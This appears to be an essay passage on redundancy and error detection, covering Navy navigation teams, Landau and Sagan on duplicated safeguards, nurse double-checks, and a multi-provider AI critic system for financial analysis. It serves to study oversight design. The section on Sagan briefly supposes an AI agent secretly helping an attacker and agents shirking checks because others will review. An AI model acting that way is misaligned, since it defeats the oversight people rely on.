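In the 1980s, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation teams on US Navy ships, work he describes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). One person can usually navigate a ship at sea. Near a port, the work becomes too much for one person, so a team of up to ten takes over.

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the routine, which the team usually repeats every three minutes. Observers on the two sides of the ship take the bearings of three landmarks and report them over an intercom. A recorder writes the numbers down and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws the three lines on a chart. Two lines would locate the ship, and the third provides a check. The three lines should almost meet at one point, so a large triangle between them means that at least one bearing is wrong.

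Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report that these teams made a surprising number of errors but corrected virtually all of them before they affected the final result. To notice someone else's error, they write, a person needs access to the behaviour or some sign of it, enough knowledge to recognize that it is wrong, attention to spare, and a suitable perspective. For example, the plotter has to treat a bearing as a direction and can see when it points to an impossible place, while the bearing observer may see only three digits on a scale.

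The sailors' knowledge overlapped because of how their careers progressed. They started by taking measurements and moved on to processing them, following the same path as the data. Anyone who received a faulty bearing had probably taken bearings in an earlier job and knew how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody designed the system this way.

In one case, a novice had to work out how far west the ship could go and still return to harbour by 16:00. It was noon, and the ship was already west of the harbour. The novice marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour. If the ship was one hour out, for example, it would have reached that point at 15:00 and returned at 19:00. The right method is to set aside one of the four available hours for the distance already covered, then sail west for half of the remaining three and turn back at 13:30. A more experienced sailor who was watching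 objected at once. Someone who knew only that the ship had to be back by 16:00 would have had to solve the problem from the beginning.

The layout of the bridge gave people access to one another's work. According to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, the team worked in four connected areas, close enough for senior members to oversee, help or take over from the others. Sailors also overheard reports meant for someone else. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, adds that the openness of the tools and conversations made it easier to step in.

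Training several people for the same work is expensive, and being able to see and hear everyone else is distracting. A heavy workload can cause more errors while leaving people less time to notice them. Some ships had an evaluator, an experienced navigator who watched the work without doing any of it. The evaluator could catch more errors, but one fewer person was available to do the calculations. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs. Hutchins also found in simulations of groups that more communication does not always help.

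Copies of one language model all have the same knowledge, much like sailors who have each done every job on the bridge, but copies running in separate contexts can't see a wrong number in another copy's context. The overlap in the ship's crew's knowledge was also more varied than it can be in a team of copies, because people at different stages of their careers used the same bearing for different purposes.

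### Landau and Sagan

In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Landau defended duplication in government. The article begins with an emergency landing in which the pilot made up for a damaged rudder by using other features of the aircraft. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and thought public agencies should be more like one.

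*DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes passages whose main argument is that every policy is an experiment and nobody can judge an experiment without something to compare it with. A government should therefore let several agencies try different strategies separately and at the same time. If an organization had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". The blog applies this argument to the F-35 fighter, which it considers hard to judge because there is no competing programme.

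Landau's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of error. A test flight can reveal a faulty part without a rival aircraft, and a computer can reject a faulty proof without a second one. The argument fits questions that no test can settle in advance better, such as which of two strategies will work. Even then, a comparison shows only which strategy did better, and both may be poor.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) examined the push for more guards at American nuclear facilities after September 11, 2001, and argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure. One reason is that additional safeguards can create a new way for everything to fail at once. In an extract on the website Farnam Street, Sagan warns that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact".

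Adding guards raises the chance that one of them will secretly help an attacker. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, and one such guard is enough to defeat the others, the risk of betrayal is 1% with ten guards and 9.5% with a hundred. Adding AI agents that can change files or approve payments raises the risk in the same way. A second agent that reads the contracts and can only object adds less risk, since the worst it can do is raise false alarms or give false reassurance.

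Sagan also warned of shirking, in which guards do less because they expect others to act. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents. The remaining danger is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the extra protection. For instance, a lead agent might accept a doubtful claim about a contract because someone else will check it.

An aircraft accident supports both Landau and Sagan. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 burst, and fragments disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The systems were similar but had separate pumps and fluid supplies, and the aviation industry had considered it impossible to lose all three. The crew kept some control by a different means, steering with the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

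Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models agencies that choose how hard to work and may not share the government's aims. Duplication can help the government if no agency shares its aims. But if one agency already does, adding others can hurt, because each may leave the work to the rest.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three arguments, including the one about shared causes of failure. A simulation can show that these effects follow from its assumptions, but not how often they occur at real plants. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* replies that Sagan's arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards. They don't prove that more guards wouldn't bring a substantial benefit, and Sagan acknowledges this.

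### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer a better test because many require two nurses to check certain medicines, and errors are common enough to count. However, hospitals' own error reports are a poor measure of how many errors occur. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors but found that they had higher rates of detected errors. Edmondson argues that these rates depend on both how many errors staff make and how willing they are to report them.

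In 2021, Westbrook and colleagues avoided this problem by watching nurses at work in a children's hospital. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, they report on 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses. The researchers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who didn't know how it had been checked compared the dose with the patient's records.

They counted a check as independent only if the second nurse worked without being told what the first had concluded. If the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, they called the check primed. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

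| Check where the hospital required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, errors were not significantly less common when nurses had double-checked. Only 36 of the checks were independent, so the result is weak evidence about independent checking. It is evidence against the kind of check nurses usually performed, in which one nurse told the other what to expect. This is like showing the second reader of the contracts the first reader's answers.

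For the other 1,577 doses, a double-check was optional, and nurses carried one out 26% of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they choose to make, but those who choose to check may also be more careful in general, and the study can't separate these explanations.

A randomized experiment gives clearer evidence that a second nurse can help. In 2018, Douglass and colleagues had pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two errors. Only 9% of nurses assigned to check alone noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33% of those assigned to double-check. For a wrong vial, the rates were 54% and 100%. The experiment had just 43 pairs, so these percentages are imprecise, and nurses may check more carefully in a simulation than on a busy ward.

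The hospital studies give Landau some support, since a second person can notice an error that the first misses. They also fit Sagan's warning that a safeguard may exist formally but do little in practice. But Westbrook and colleagues did not measure whether the first nurse became less careful or the second relied on the first, so shirking is only one possible explanation for the required checks' poor results.

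### One developer's model reviewing another's

Some AI products now use a model from one developer to review the work of a model from another. Controlled tests of verifiers from a different model family than the model they check suggest that this should help. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe one such product, which their company, Isotopes AI, made for analysing financial data. Only Isotopes AI has reported results for it.

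A planner first sets out the steps and the standards that the result must meet, and the user approves this plan. Other agents then write and run programs to process the data. Critics examine the programs, charts and final results, and any critic can reject the work and send it back, an authority that many AI reviewers lack. Writers and critics run on models from different providers so that they are less likely to share mistakes.

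Their evidence is more limited. The system gives agents summaries, data descriptions and sample rows instead of the full data, to protect private data and keep contexts short. In one task, the critic noticed that a program had failed to extract invoice numbers from some documents and sent it back until it extracted them. A missing number is easy to notice in a summary. If the program had extracted a plausible but wrong number, a critic from any developer might have needed the invoice itself to catch the error.

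Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report the outcomes of 522 sessions with customers:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Critics approved the first attempt | 130 |
| Corrected after the code critic objected | 337 |
| Corrected after the chart critic objected | 7 |
| Corrected after the critic of the final output objected | 7 |
| User rejected the result | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that the system succeeded in 92.1% of sessions and that the critics intercepted over 90% of errors. The first figure counts every result that the user did not reject, including any errors the user failed to notice. The second is slightly too high by the paper's own counts, since the critics resolved 351 of the 392 sessions that needed correction, or 89.5%. Those 351 also include any unnecessary corrections, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how often critics rejected good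 work.

The paper also multiplies the rates at which errors passed each stage and notes that the product matches the share of results that users rejected. The rates come from the same 522 sessions, so their product must equal that share (41/522) apart from rounding. The match is therefore not evidence that the critics' errors are independent.

The critics don't overlap much. The code critic and the chart critic examine different things, and they never disagreed. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues regard this as a strength and recommend adding critics for new kinds of error instead of duplicating existing ones. But it leaves the code critic as the only specialist checker for most faults in a program. Only the critic of the final output provided a real second check, and it caught 7 of the 48 faulty results that reached it.

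In a more direct test, the system reconciled nine invoices with a company's expenses and got the right answer in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a single model. With so few trials, this difference could easily be due to chance. The two also had different budgets, since the single model finished in one or two minutes and the system took about four. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked the single model to check itself, it abandoned the right answer in three of five trials. But they tested this only in trials where the model had started with the right answer, so there were no errors for checking to correct.

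None of these tests compares critics from another provider with critics from the same one. The product's results could equally come from mixing developers, the extra attempts, the agreed standards or running the programs on real data. Finding the cause would require giving the same work to both kinds of critic and having an expert judge every objection and approval.

In the 392 sessions that needed correction, repeated attempts accounted for 38.6% of the credits customers spent. They added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. This increase excludes the additional cost of the critics' first review, because the paper counts that review as part of the first attempt.

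### Cases without a catch rate

A single well-documented case can show how a safeguard fails. In the Ariane 5 case, the Inquiry Board had the memory of both recovered units, and simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the whole chain of events. This is strong evidence that identical spares can fail together. Knowing how often they do would require records of every time a standby unit took over successfully, but such successes seldom lead to an inquiry.

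A catch rate is the number of errors caught divided by all the errors made. Working systems usually record only the errors that somebody caught or that later caused trouble. Seifert and Hutchins report that navigation teams corrected virtually all their errors, but they could count only the errors that they or the team noticed. A rate based on reported errors can also rank safeguards in the wrong order. If one hospital ward makes 50 errors and reports 40, while another makes 100 and reports 20, the ward with fewer errors appears to have made twice as many.

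Comparing two reviewers' lists of errors seems to allow an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose a report contains 100 errors and each reviewer finds 60. If they work independently, about 36 errors will be on both lists, and 60 × 60 / 36 gives the correct total of 100. But if both find the same kinds of error easy to spot, 48 might be on both lists, and the formula gives 75. Together the reviewers have found 72 different errors, so by this estimate they missed only 3, when they really missed 28. The method is therefore least reliable when reviewers share blind spots, even though an organization most needs it then.

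The buyer can do better by having lawyers recheck some of the claims on which both readers agree. The common-shock example has 892 such claims, 46 of them wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain about five errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many remain. A different pair of models, or contracts from another industry, would need a new sample.
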